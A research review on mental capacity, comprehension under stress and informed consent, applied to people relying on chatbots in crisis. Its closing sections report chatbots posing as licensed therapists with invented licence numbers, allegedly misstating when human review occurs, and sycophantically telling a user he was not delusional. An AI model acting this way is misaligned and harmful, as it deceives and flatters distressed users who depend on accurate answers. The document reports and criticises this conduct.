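Before publishing the MacCAT-T, Grisso and Appelbaum used earlier versions of its questions to find out how many depressed patients have difficulties like Daniel's. In 1995 they reported on 92 people in hospital with major depression. Twenty-two of them (24 per cent) were impaired in at least one ability: 11 in appreciation, 7 in reasoning and 5 in understanding. These counts add up to 23, so only one patient was impaired in more than one ability.

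### Depression

*Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) screened 1,585 papers and found only 17 relevant publications, seven of which were ethical discussions rather than studies of patients. The studies found that depression can impair capacity, especially when severe, but differed on how often it does.

Gareth Owen, who co-wrote the review, led one of these studies, which covered 350 consecutive admissions to the Maudsley Hospital in London. His team judged clinically whether each patient had capacity, using the MacCAT-T as a guide rather than relying on its scores alone. In 2008 they reported that 31 per cent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 44 per cent.

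Two studies of people referred for electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment mostly for severe depression, had different results. In Bean and colleagues' study, physicians judged 21 of 96 inpatients unable to consent. Lapid and colleagues gave the MacCAT-T to 40 severely depressed inpatients, who generally scored well. The 11 who also had psychotic symptoms did worse on appreciation, but all scored at least 2 out of 4.

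Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the MacCAT-T measures appreciation badly in depressed people. Its designers took the concept of appreciation from American court cases, many of them about patients with schizophrenia who refused antipsychotic drugs because they did not believe they were ill. Depressed patients often know they are ill, but some can't imagine recovering or let evidence change their certainty that they won't. The scoring rules allow a zero when severe depression strongly influences a patient's denial that treatment could help, but they give interviewers little guidance on how to recognise this influence. It is easy to miss because the patient's reasons often sound sensible. Appelbaum and a colleague wrote in 1982 that depression "masquerades as, 'Just the way I would think if it happened to me'".

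If interviewers do miss it, the studies underestimate how often depression impairs appreciation. That might explain why Vollmann, Bauer and colleagues (2003), in *Competence of mentally ill patients*, found reasoning to be the weakest ability in their 35 depressed inpatients. (The summary table in Hindmarch and colleagues' review says appreciation, but that row repeats Grisso and Appelbaum's figures for 92 patients. The review's text says reasoning.)

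### What a cut-off does to the percentages

The highest rates of impairment in depression come from Olié and colleagues, who interviewed 60 depressed inpatients at two French hospitals in 2021 and excluded anyone with current psychotic symptoms. They classed understanding as impaired in 36 patients (60 per cent), reasoning in 32 (53 per cent) and appreciation in 18 (30 per cent). Grisso and Appelbaum had found impaired understanding in 5 per cent of depressed patients.

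The strict cutoff in the French study probably explains much of the gap in measured understanding between depressed people in France and America. Olié and colleagues counted anyone who scored below 5 out of 6 as impaired, which left little room for forgetting a side effect. The median score was 4.62, so a cutoff of 4.6 would have reduced the proportion of these patients counted as impaired from 60 per cent to about half.

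Vollmann and colleagues applied several combinations of standards to the same 35 depressed patients and found that between 2.9 and 20 per cent were impaired, depending on the combination. The patients' own physicians, who relied on clinical experience, thought that one of the 35 lacked competence. An Irish study of psychiatric inpatients found that 1.9 per cent had no capacity for treatment decisions, 50.7 per cent had partial capacity and 47.4 per cent had full capacity. The rate of impairment in that study is about 2 per cent if only patients with no capacity are counted, and about 53 per cent if those with partial capacity are included.

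Percentages also depend on whom clinicians choose to assess. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of hospital records, reports that the patient lacked capacity in 111 of 211 assessed admissions for depression and neurotic disorders (53 per cent). But clinicians had recorded an assessment for only 6.5 per cent of such admissions, presumably the ones they were worried about. The 111 are about 3 per cent of all admissions with those diagnoses. The real rate is probably between 3 and 53 per cent, and the records can't narrow it down.

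I would therefore put more weight on comparisons within a study than on any single percentage. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* gives a rough idea of the overall level. It cites a review of 37 studies of psychiatric patients with various diagnoses, in which a median of 29 per cent lacked capacity for treatment decisions. The middle half of the results ranged from 22 to 44 per cent.

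### A past suicide attempt and a present crisis

Olié and colleagues compared 33 patients who had attempted suicide with 27 who had not. Those who had attempted suicide scored lower on all four abilities. Their median score for reasoning was 4 out of 8, against 7 for the other patients, and their median for understanding was 4.4 out of 6, against 5.3.

People with a past suicide attempt were also more depressed, with a median of 27 on a standard depression questionnaire against 15 for the others, so the researchers adjusted for severity of depression and for insight, meaning awareness of one's own condition. After the adjustment, people with a past attempt still scored 1.1 points lower on reasoning, 0.68 lower on appreciation and 0.52 lower on expressing a choice. The difference in understanding shrank to 0.45 points and could have been due to chance. Severity mattered at least as much for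 reasoning. Each extra point on the depression questionnaire was associated with a reasoning score 0.13 points lower, so the 12-point gap between the groups would account for about 1.6 points.

The part that remains warrants caution. The same psychiatrist took each patient's history of suicide attempts and conducted the capacity interview, so he could have known which group a patient was in when he scored the answers. Also, 79 per cent of the patients with a past attempt were taking drugs for anxiety, compared with 48 per cent of the others. Some of these drugs cause drowsiness and poor memory, and the analysis did not adjust for their use.

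The paper's title refers to "suicidal patients", but the researchers asked whether people had ever attempted suicide, not whether they were suicidal at the time. The attempt group would include a woman of 50 who took an overdose at 19 and had not thought of suicide since, but not a man who had spent the week planning his death and had never acted on it. We may learn something from the study about people who are prone to suicidal crises, but not how a crisis affects someone's capacity while it lasts.

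Owen's team in London came closer to answering that question because they recorded recent self-harm. Of the 200 patients they interviewed in full, 45 had attempted suicide or seriously injured themselves in the two weeks before admission or since. Thirty-one of those 45 (69 per cent) had capacity to make the main decision about their treatment. Recent serious self-harm was more common among the patients with capacity than among those without it. However, most of the patients who lacked capacity had psychosis or mania and had come into hospital for other reasons, so this difference does not show that being suicidal protects capacity.

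These interviews also took place after the worst moment had passed, mostly within three days of admission. The researchers acknowledged that they could have missed rapid changes in capacity during intoxication or emotional crises, such as those surrounding self-harm. Some of the 31 may therefore have lacked capacity when they hurt themselves.

Pavlou, Efstathiou and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making competence in patients with depression and a history of suicide attempt*, reviewed 20 studies, most of which used the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task people pick cards from several decks and have to learn that the decks with the biggest wins lose money in the long run. In most of the studies, patients with a history of depression and self-harm did significantly worse than healthy people. But the task does not measure capacity to consent, because nobody explains a treatment to the patients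 or asks what they think of it. A person could do badly on the task and still explain clearly why she does not want to go into hospital.

Clinicians cannot determine whether a patient has capacity just by checking that they are awake and know what day it is. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, warn that patients with suicidal thoughts may be alert and oriented and still have significantly impaired capacity. A suicidal statement is a good reason to assess capacity, but it does not by itself show that capacity is impaired. Some psychiatrists argue that capacity, rather than the level of suicide risk, should determine when anyone may intervene against a person's will.

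### Psychosis and mania

Psychosis and mania impair capacity far more often than depression does. In the 2008 London study, 60 per cent of patients across all diagnoses lacked capacity, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. The table gives the main diagnoses of the 200 patients who had full interviews, as reported in *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009).

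| Main diagnosis | Patients | Lacked capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder, manic episode | 23 | 22 | 96% |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Schizophrenia | 39 | 31 | 79% |
| Psychotic episode | 44 | 29 | 66% |
| Depression | 46 | 15 | 33% |
| Bipolar disorder, depressive episode | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Personality disorder | 15 | 1 | 7% |

Some of the rows have very small samples, but the difference between mania and depression is much too large to be due to chance. It also comes from a single study that used the same method throughout.

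For people with psychosis, insight was the best guide to capacity. On a 28-point insight scale, a cut-off of 15 correctly classified 87 per cent of the psychotic patients who lacked capacity and 83 per cent of those who had it. Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* and found the same link between insight and capacity among people living in the community. In two studies, each of 60 outpatients with schizophrenia, those with more insight were better at weighing up their treatment and expressing a choice.

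Insight was a much poorer guide to capacity in people with depression and other non-psychotic disorders. Everyone who had capacity had fairly good insight, but so did more than half of those who lacked capacity. One depressed woman told the London team that her low mood came from an illness, and got full marks on that question. But she experienced the illness as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her. The researchers judged that she lacked capacity to decide about medication.

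Low mood is just as hard to interpret without knowing the diagnosis. In the non-psychotic group, patients with more severely depressed mood were more likely to lack capacity. In the psychotic group, they were less likely to lack it, if there was a relationship at all. Patients who begin to realise that they are seriously ill have a reason to be sad, and Owen and colleagues suggest that a psychotic patient's low mood may be a sign of insight.

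### Regaining capacity

Many patients regain capacity within weeks, though estimates of how many vary widely. In one study that Vincens Pons and colleagues review, 37.5 per cent of 56 people with psychosis lacked capacity when they entered hospital involuntarily. The figure fell to 17.9 per cent after six weeks of treatment and 5.4 per cent after twelve.

Recovery looked slower in London, where Owen's team followed up only the patients who had lacked capacity at the start. They re-interviewed 94 of these 115 people, either at discharge or after a month, and 35 (37 per cent) had regained capacity. Of those 35, 83 per cent said, looking back, that doctors had made the right decisions for them. Vincens Pons and colleagues mistakenly give this figure as the proportion who regained capacity.

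Owen, Chis Ster and colleagues (2010), in *Regaining mental capacity for treatment decisions following psychiatric admission*, found that the odds of regaining capacity within about a month were roughly five times as high for depression as for schizophrenia and schizoaffective disorder, and three to four times as high for mania. The margins of error are wide. Still, nearly everyone with mania severe enough to need hospital admission seems to lose capacity, and they seem to regain it comparatively quickly.

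### People outside hospital

Applying these percentages to chatbot users would give results that are close to meaningless, mainly because hospitals admit the people who are most unwell. One example would be multiplying OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania by the rates in the table.

Suppose that 1,000 people have depression and 50 of them lack the capacity to decide about treatment. If 15 of those 50 go into hospital, but only 33 of the other 950 do, then 31 per cent of the inpatients lack capacity, as in London, compared with 5 per cent of everyone with depression. I made up these numbers, and the real ones could be quite different, but we can't work them out from an inpatient study alone.

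The few studies of outpatients find better-preserved abilities. Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 26 women with depression about whether to take part in research, and most did well, scoring an average of 23.3 out of 26 for understanding. Vincens Pons and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of 65 outpatients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder understood the information about injectable medication, though many had a poorer grasp of their own condition. *Capacity to consent to psychotherapy* describes an interview that psychologists tried on 108 patients who needed psychotherapy, which is closer to the help people seek from a chatbot. Two raters agreed fairly well about patients' understanding but not about their appreciation, which was the hardest ability to measure and the one that depression seems most likely to damage.

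All of these outpatients were in contact with a clinic, and the researchers did not select them for being in crisis. None of the studies included people who message a chatbot alone at night because they can't bear to call anyone. The studies' rates of incapacity could be too high or too low for that group. Most are probably less ill than psychiatric inpatients, which would make incapacity rarer, but they may be writing at the worst moment of the crisis, perhaps drunk, rather than two days later on a ward. In London, 23 of the 30 patients who were dependent on alcohol or drugs had capacity when the researchers saw them, but this is weak evidence that someone would have capacity while intoxicated.

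The hospital studies also measured capacity for particular decisions, usually whether to take a medicine or stay on the ward. Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018), in *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, found that only 31 per cent of 84 psychotic inpatients could make the treatment decision, and that the same patient's capacity can differ between deciding about treatment and deciding whether to join a research project. A rate for one decision is therefore a poor guide to the decisions a chatbot user faces, many of which are easier.

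The comparison between illnesses is more likely than the percentages to hold outside hospital. A user who writes that she wants to die may well be able to decide whom to call and what help to accept. There is more reason to doubt the capacity of a user who has not slept for four days and feels wonderful, even if he expresses no distress.

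## How much do people understand under acute stress, and what helps?

Under stress, even people who have the capacity to decide may take in very little of what a doctor tells them. Psychologists have measured this effect in laboratory volunteers, and hospital doctors face it whenever they ask someone having a heart attack to join a clinical trial.

### What stress does to thinking

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 experiments with 2,486 participants. The experimenters put some participants under acute stress, for example by making them speak in front of judges or hold a hand in ice water, and compared their scores on mental tests with those of an unstressed group.

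Stress reduced working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In one common test of working memory, people hear a string of letters and say whether each matches the one two or three places earlier. Stress also reduced cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules or ways of thinking, though only six of the experiments measured it.

On average, acute stress had small effects, lowering working memory scores by 0.20 standard deviations and flexibility scores by 0.30. If you picked one stressed and one unstressed volunteer at random, the unstressed one would have the better working memory score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if stress made no difference. But the effect on working memory depended heavily on how much people had to remember. Scores fell by only 0.05 standard deviations with a lighter load and by 0.30 with a heavy one. For a heavy load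 in the most carefully controlled kind of experiment, Shields and colleagues estimated a drop of 0.52, which would put the unstressed volunteer ahead about 64 times in 100.

Informed consent requires a patient to hold a lot of information in mind. She has to remember the risks of an operation while the surgeon describes the alternative, and then compare both with doing nothing. She may understand each sentence and still have forgotten the first option by the time she hears about the third.

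Experiments only partly support the usual explanation, which is that a threat takes up much of a person's limited attention. On that account, a man wondering whether he will die has less attention left for the difference between two drugs. If stress simply focused attention, stressed people should have been better at ignoring distractions, but they were slightly worse. They were better at stopping automatic responses. Shields and colleagues conclude that stressed people react more to whatever stands out, while keeping more control over what they do. A frightened reader might therefore fix on one alarming word in a page of information and miss the sentence that qualifies it.

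We don't know how long to wait before explaining something to a person who has had a shock. Doses of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, impair working memory at first and improve it after about an hour. After real stress, the impairment seemed to grow with time, but the delay no longer made a clear difference once the researchers allowed for how well each experiment was controlled.

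The volunteers had no known psychiatric disorder, and few of them were probably as frightened as someone in a suicidal crisis. More severe stressors impaired working memory more, which suggests that the laboratory figures understate the impairment in a crisis, but an experiment to confirm this would be unethical.

### Hearing bad news

Emotion can also change how people read a consent form. Derry, Reid and Prigerson (2019), in *Advanced cancer patients’ understanding of prognostic information*, describe an experiment in which volunteers watched either a neutral film clip or one that made them afraid, angry or sad. They then read a consent form for a clinical trial while a device tracked their eyes. Compared with the neutral group, the frightened and angry readers spent longer on the details of the procedure, but all three emotional groups understood the trial's benefits less accurately. Time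 spent on a page is therefore poor evidence that the reader has understood it.

Something similar seems to happen with real patients. In a study of people with advanced cancer, which Derry and colleagues also review, patients and their doctors each reported after an appointment whether the latest scan had shown the disease getting worse, staying stable or improving. Patients were less likely to give the same answer as their doctor if they had arrived very anxious or if the scan showed the disease getting worse. We can't separate the effects of anxiety from those of the news itself in this study, because sicker patients have more reason to be anxious and are more likely to hear news they would rather not believe.

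Patients often remember little of a consultation in which they receive bad news. van Osch, Sep and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing patients' anxiety and uncertainty, and improving recall in bad news consultations*, describe a possible reason, the attentional narrowing hypothesis. It holds that the emotional arousal caused by the news interferes with processing other information. If so, we might expect patients not to remember what the doctor says after the diagnosis.

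The online experiment in *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression* found the opposite. People with cancer or depression watched a video of a doctor giving a diagnosis of their illness. They recalled 61 per cent of the information that came before the diagnosis and 77 per cent of what came after it. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the two sets of facts were different and watching a video is much less upsetting than hearing the news about oneself. The participants also recalled 78 per cent of the important information but only 44 per cent of the secondary information. A doctor with many things to tell a shocked patient should probably decide which ones the patient most needs to remember.

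Kindness may calm people, but its effect on memory is uncertain. *The power of clinicians' affective communication* (2014), an experiment with 50 healthy women who stood in for patients, concluded that reassuring patients that their doctor would not abandon them could reduce physiological arousal and increase recall. A later review, *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, covers one trial in which supportive messages improved recall and another in which they did not. In the online experiment, an empathic doctor made no significant difference.

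Distressed patients may know less partly because doctors tell them less, and not only because of their mental state. Derry and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave primary care physicians a prognosis and randomly varied whether the imaginary patient was distressed. The physicians were less willing to share the prognosis when the patient was distressed. Cancer patients with anxiety disorders were less comfortable asking questions.

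### Consent during a heart attack

Doctors who want to compare emergency treatments for heart attacks have to recruit patients within minutes. The patients are often in pain and may have had sedatives or opioids. In a survey of more than 700 Swedish cardiologists, 44 per cent thought such patients were not fit to answer a question about joining a trial.

Few people asked to join a heart-attack trial read the information sheet. Gobat, Gal and colleagues (2015), in *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research*, reviewed two such trials in which researchers had asked about this. In one, 19 per cent of 367 participants had read the sheet, and in the other, 28 per cent of 103 had. Among people who declined to take part, only 7 to 8 per cent had read it. So the people who refused were, if anything, less informed than those who agreed, at least by the written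 information.

The Swedish trial VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART used a more realistic consent process. It compared two established blood-thinning drugs in patients having an urgent procedure to open a blocked artery. Patients with the most urgent type of heart attack heard a short explanation, agreed aloud in front of a witness, and signed a form after the procedure. Those with the less urgent type signed beforehand.

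Olsson, Ring and colleagues (2020), in *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction*, surveyed 414 patients about a week after their heart attacks, asking four questions. Ninety-four per cent remembered being asked to take part, and most of those felt positive about it. Eighty-eight per cent wanted no more information than they had received. Sixty-eight per cent wanted doctors to consult them before enrolling them, 5 per cent would have preferred to hear about it afterwards, and 27 per cent didn't mind.

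These answers are encouraging, but they come from a favourable sample. The trial's own research nurses made the calls and spoke only to people who had agreed to join. Patients with the most urgent heart attacks were less positive than the others (79 per cent against 91 per cent). Olsson and colleagues also did not ask what the patients had understood.

A British trial of the same two drugs, HEAT-PPCI, enrolled patients without asking and sought their consent afterwards. Only 4 of 1,829 refused. In the Swedish trial, 6.1 per cent of the people whom doctors asked beforehand said no. At that rate, about 110 of the British patients would have refused. The two countries may differ, but it is also much easier to refuse a treatment before having it than after, so the low number of British refusals is weak evidence that patients don't care about being consulted.

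American patients gave more mixed answers. Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Consent*, interviewed 92 people who had joined a trial during a heart attack, on average 2.8 years earlier. Fifty-seven remembered the trial or hearing about one like it. Of these, 47 were glad to have been asked first, but 15 (26 per cent) would have preferred their doctor to enrol them and ask later whether they wanted to stay in, so at least five people agreed with both statements. They may have appreciated being asked but disliked having to decide. When the researchers analysed these interviews together with others about stroke trials, they found that people who felt less certain about their decision were also less keen on having been asked.

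When interviewers asked 52 of the heart-attack patients to explain the trial they had joined, only three said that it compared different treatments. Yet 91 per cent of those who remembered the trial felt they had been able to decide whether to join.

Dickert and colleagues think it is worth asking patients even when they understand little, because asking shows respect and gives them a chance to refuse. This is a good argument, and the Swedish refusals support it. But a patient who agrees without knowing that the trial compares treatments has given permission, not informed consent.

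### Remembering, approving and understanding

In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues (2023) tested how well 18 heart-attack patients in Canada understood what they had agreed to when they joined a trial. Twelve had agreed after paramedics read them a script in the ambulance. The other six had given written consent to join one of two other trials. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions within three days.

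The spoken group averaged 61 out of 100 and the written group 65. The researchers classed scores from 41 to 70 as partial understanding, which is generous because they gave half marks for "do not know". A patient who chose that answer every time would have scored 50. On how the trial assigned treatments, the spoken group averaged 37.5, lower than if they had all answered "do not know". The spoken group met the paper's standard for "adequate" understanding on fewer than half of the 17 topics, although the paper concludes that patients adequately understood most components of spoken consent.

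The spoken group scored much higher on side effects (71 against 33), but this is weak evidence that speech works better than writing. The patients were in different trials with different treatments, and in a group of six, one person's answer can move the average by 17 points. The paper's figures on attitudes are even harder to use. According to one table, all 18 patients disagreed that they could leave the trial whenever they wished, but both groups scored above 80 when tested on that point, so someone probably swapped the labels.

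The table sets out what each team measured in heart-attack patients.

| Study | When patients answered | Remembered | Approved | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | About a week later | 94% remembered the request | 88% wanted no more information | Not tested |
| Dickert and colleagues | 2.8 years later on average | 62% remembered the trial | 83% were glad someone had asked | 3 of 52 said it compared treatments |
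| Kashur and colleagues | Within three days | Not tested | Unclear | 61 out of 100 (spoken), 65 (written) |

A good result in one of the last three columns is weak evidence of good results in the other two. A patient can remember that a doctor asked a question but have no idea what it was. Satisfaction is even less informative, because people who have misunderstood something usually don't know it. A patient who wants no further information may have understood everything, may trust the staff, or may just want the pain to stop.

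Studies outside cardiology have found the same gap. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95 per cent of patients said they had understood a research consent form with several parts, but for each part, 10 to 16 per cent gave answers that did not match the record, mostly because they left out something they had agreed to. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study from June 2026, also found that how well people thought they had understood differed from how well they did on a test, so asking people whether they understand mainly measures their confidence.

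### Shorter forms, drawings and videos

In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) tested the obvious remedy, a shorter form, in START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. They randomly assigned 154 clinics to use either a standard form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821 words, with tables, bulleted lists and simpler sentences. After signing, 4,229 participants completed a survey.

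Overall comprehension and satisfaction did not differ significantly between people who received the concise form and those who received the standard one. Eighty per cent of the concise-form group knew that chance would decide when they started treatment, compared with 82 per cent of the standard-form group. Still, the researchers had cut more than two-thirds of the text without any measurable loss, which is a reason to prefer the short version. Staff explanations may also have influenced the result. About half the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial, and a good conversation could make up for shortcomings in either form. Earlier reviews that Grady and colleagues cite found that extended discussion was one of the most promising ways to improve comprehension.

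Drawings have produced a clearer benefit. *Medical graphics to improve patient understanding and anxiety* (Brand, Hornig and colleagues, 2023) studied 301 patients in Berlin, average age 81, who were about to have a heart valve replaced through a catheter. All read the official form and talked to a doctor. Half then received a 22-page comic about the procedure, and the other half a booklet about the hospital. An hour later, the comic group answered 12.8 of 14 questions correctly on average and the other group 11.3, so the comic cut the number of wrong answers by more than half.

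Patients with cognitive impairment gained most, scoring 12.6 with the comic and 10.9 without it. With the comic, they scored slightly higher than unimpaired patients who had received the hospital booklet (12.0). Anxiety also fell by 5.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 0.8 points in the other group.

It is less certain that the drawings were responsible, because the comic group went over the facts a second time while the other patients read about something else. A plain written summary might have helped as much, but the experiment did not include one. The patients also had a planned operation and an hour to read, unlike patients in an ambulance.

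Video has a more mixed record. In *The effects of informed consent format on preoperative anxiety*, Torres-Lagares, Heras-Meseguer and colleagues (2013) gave 91 patients the same information about having a lower wisdom tooth removed, either in conversation, in writing or as the voice-over to a film. Patients then rated the effect on their anxiety from −3 (much more anxious) to +3 (much calmer). The average rating was +0.97 for conversation, +0.29 for writing and −0.57 for the film. The film showed the extraction, so the sight of surgery may have upset people, rather than the video format. The researchers excluded anxious patients, who might have reacted more strongly, and did not test comprehension.

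Other teams did test it and found no advantage for video. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, a randomised trial from 2026, 87 per cent of people who read an electronic form scored at least 5 out of 7. When the form came with a video of a physician, a patient or an animation, 84 to 87 per cent did. The review *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* includes 20 comparisons of electronic consent with paper. Some found better understanding with electronic consent, others found no significant difference, and none found worse understanding.

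The most useful result may come from *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*. People got about 90 per cent of the factual questions right whether they had watched a video or read a form, but only about 35 per cent of each group correctly answered the one question that required them to draw an inference from the facts. That question may just have been hard. But if the pattern is general, many comprehension tests are too easy, because a person making a decision has to work out what the facts imply.

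### Asking people to say it back

In teach-back, the clinician asks the patient to restate the information and corrects any mistakes, much as in a MacCAT-T interview. Teach-back has a different purpose, though, because the clinician uses a patient's failed first attempt to learn what to explain better.

The studies of stress give good reasons to use teach-back. Patients misjudge their own understanding, so someone has to check it, and a second explanation gives a person with an overloaded working memory another chance to take in the information. The Romanian researchers recommend teach-back particularly for points that people commonly misunderstand, such as what will happen if they refuse a procedure. Derry and colleagues suggest asking upset patients to summarise the conversation, either at the end of the appointment or at the next one.

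These recommendations are based on the problem, and neither paper tested the remedy. The Berlin trial offers some indirect support because going over the information again helped, but nobody there asked the patients to explain anything. A frightened person might also experience the request as an exam. Clinicians usually try to avoid this by presenting the request as a check on their own explanation.

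Better explanations may not be enough for someone who is too upset to use them. Derry and colleagues report that communication training made oncologists more empathic and patient-centred but did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis. They argue that doctors should also help patients manage their distress before and after the conversation.

### What could carry over to a text conversation

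The closest comparison to a chatbot is an online trial in Sweden for people who wanted to drink less. They signed up by text message and gave consent on a web page, without talking to a clinician. *Randomized study of two different consent procedures on recall* (Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson, Collier and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 2,437 of them to see either all the information on one page or a layout where they had to click on links to learn how the researchers would handle their data and report the results.

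About 90 per cent consented with either layout. Two months later, people who had needed to click were less likely to recall reading whom to contact with a complaint, or that nobody would be able to trace their data to their phone number once the project ended. Recall was also poor for information that everyone saw. A fifth of those who replied did not remember reading that there would be two groups, and only half of those who had received the support tool straight away knew that they had. Nearly half the participants never answered the questions, and those who did may have been more attentive.

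Ulfsdotter Gunnarsson and colleagues also cite an experiment with a consent form of only 71 words. People still did badly on questions about it, and none asked for the additional information offered. The finding about links seems likely to apply to chatbots too. If a fact matters to a user's safety, it should be in the conversation, because few people will look for it elsewhere and those in distress have less attention to spare.

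The findings on working memory should also apply to chatbots, since they concern people rather than the medium. They support giving a distressed user one or two facts at a time, with the most important first. Text has an advantage over speech because it stays on the screen, so a user who gets lost can scroll up and reread it. A chatbot loses that advantage if it gives a panicking person nine bullet points at once.

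A record of a conversation has risks as well. McHugh, Lewis and colleagues (1995), in *The efficacy of audiotapes in promoting psychological well-being in cancer patients*, recorded the consultations of 117 patients who were about to receive bad news, and gave a randomly selected group their tapes to take home. Six months later, patients who had the tape remembered significantly more about their illness than those who didn't. But among patients with a poor prognosis, distress improved less in those who had the tape. A saved chatbot conversation could likewise help someone remember what they were told to do, but rereading it could also prolong their distress.

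Teach-back is easy to imitate in text but harder to do well, because a clinician can hear hesitation and see a blank look, while a chatbot has only the typed reply, which the user may have copied from the chatbot's message. Asking what the user would do in a particular situation would be a better check than asking them to repeat the information, because people did badly on the question that required an inference. It is unknown whether someone in crisis would tolerate such questions. The section "What would disclosure that adapts to the user's state look like?" covers the design of these checks.

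The heart-attack patients' high satisfaction is the finding that applies least to chatbot users. Olsson and colleagues think it may partly reflect patients' strong confidence in healthcare professionals. That confidence was reasonable in the Swedish trial, because doctors had examined the patients, were treating them anyway, and were choosing between two well-known drugs. Patients who misunderstood the trial were still under a cardiologist's care, whereas a chatbot user may act alone on a misunderstood answer.

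## What would informed consent to relying on a chatbot require?

People don't sign a consent form before confiding in a friend or reading a self-help book. If relying on a chatbot is more like either of these than like having an operation, informed consent is the wrong thing to ask for.

The comparison with a friend is weaker than it looks, because people already know what to expect from a friend. A woman who tells a friend at midnight that she wants to die knows roughly how the friend will react, that the friend may ring her sister, and that the friend has no medical training. She already has most of the information a consent procedure would give her. Chatbot users often lack the equivalent knowledge about the chatbot. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental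 health support at least once a month. Some wrongly believed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected these conversations as it would protect what they told a licensed therapist.

Wallace's point that obligations depend on what a product does to its user complicates the comparison with books, because a chatbot does things a book cannot, and each of them has to be explained. If a chatbot has a memory, users need to know what it keeps, and if it answers people in crisis, they need to know whether anyone else will find out.

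Some companies have also invited the comparison with therapy. *Waiting for a digital therapist* points out that the website of Woebot, a therapy chatbot that has since closed, called it a "personal mental health ally" and promised no appointments or waiting rooms, which is an advantage over a therapist but not over a book.

Wallace is less convincing on access to support. He argues that if people can only benefit from a product by misunderstanding it, the access it offers is unstable. But a man who wrongly thinks a chatbot cares about him may still get through a bad night because of that belief. His misunderstanding is a good reason to explain the product better, but not to keep him from using it until he passes a test.

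### Consent as a waiver

Companies might welcome a consent requirement for the wrong reason. In a lawsuit, a user who has ticked a box about the chatbot's limits appears to have accepted the risk.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI, in its response that November, attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

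These are two sides' arguments in a lawsuit, and OpenAI was relying on its terms of use rather than on informed consent, but a company that had collected a consent form could use it in the same way. More than 100 suggestions to seek help are not evidence that a suicidal 16-year-old understood what he was relying on. If he kept relying on it anyway, that is a reason to doubt that telling him to seek help was enough.

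Medicine has a partial answer to this problem. A patient who signs a consent form accepts the risks of a properly performed operation, but the surgeon is still responsible for performing it badly. Consent to relying on a chatbot could likewise cover the limits of a carefully made product, while the company remained responsible for faults it could reasonably have fixed. Without such a rule, asking users for consent could leave them worse off. One clinician who took part in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of chatbots' refusals in mental health conversations, said that explaining the limits "protects the person who created it and the person using it". The explanation should protect the creator only from complaints about limits that the user understood.

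### What a user would need to know

Professional codes require therapists to explain the goals and techniques of treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, according to *Ethical Decision-Making Guidelines for Mental Health Clinicians* (Pillay, 2025). *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label more like the one on a food packet. It has eight sections and about 40 fields, with the basic information written for a sixth-grade reading level. Its designers have not yet tested it. Forty fields could help a clinician compare products, but a distressed person can take in only a few facts at once, and five seem hard to leave out.

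Users would first need to know that the system is software that generates text, with no clinician behind it unless the company has arranged for one. They can't reliably find this out by asking the chatbot. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media in which chatbots from Character.AI and Meta posed as licensed therapists and made up degrees and licence numbers.

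Users also need to know what will happen in an emergency, especially whether a person will see what they have typed. *Fatal deception* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Joshua Enneking, aged 26. The lawsuit alleges that he asked ChatGPT what would trigger a human review, and that it answered that contacting the authorities required "imminent plans with specifics". It alleges that he then described his plan in detail, believing this would set off a safety procedure, and that the chatbot continued the conversation. These allegations are unproved, but if they are true, accurate information about what happens in an emergency would have been more useful to him than repeated reminders that he was talking to an AI.

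Chatbots make mistakes that sound plausible and tend to favour what the user already thinks. Because of this tendency to agree, which researchers call sycophancy, asking the same chatbot again is a poor way to check an answer. Allan Brooks, another man who sued OpenAI, asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether he sounded delusional. According to his complaint, it reassured him with answers such as "Not even remotely".

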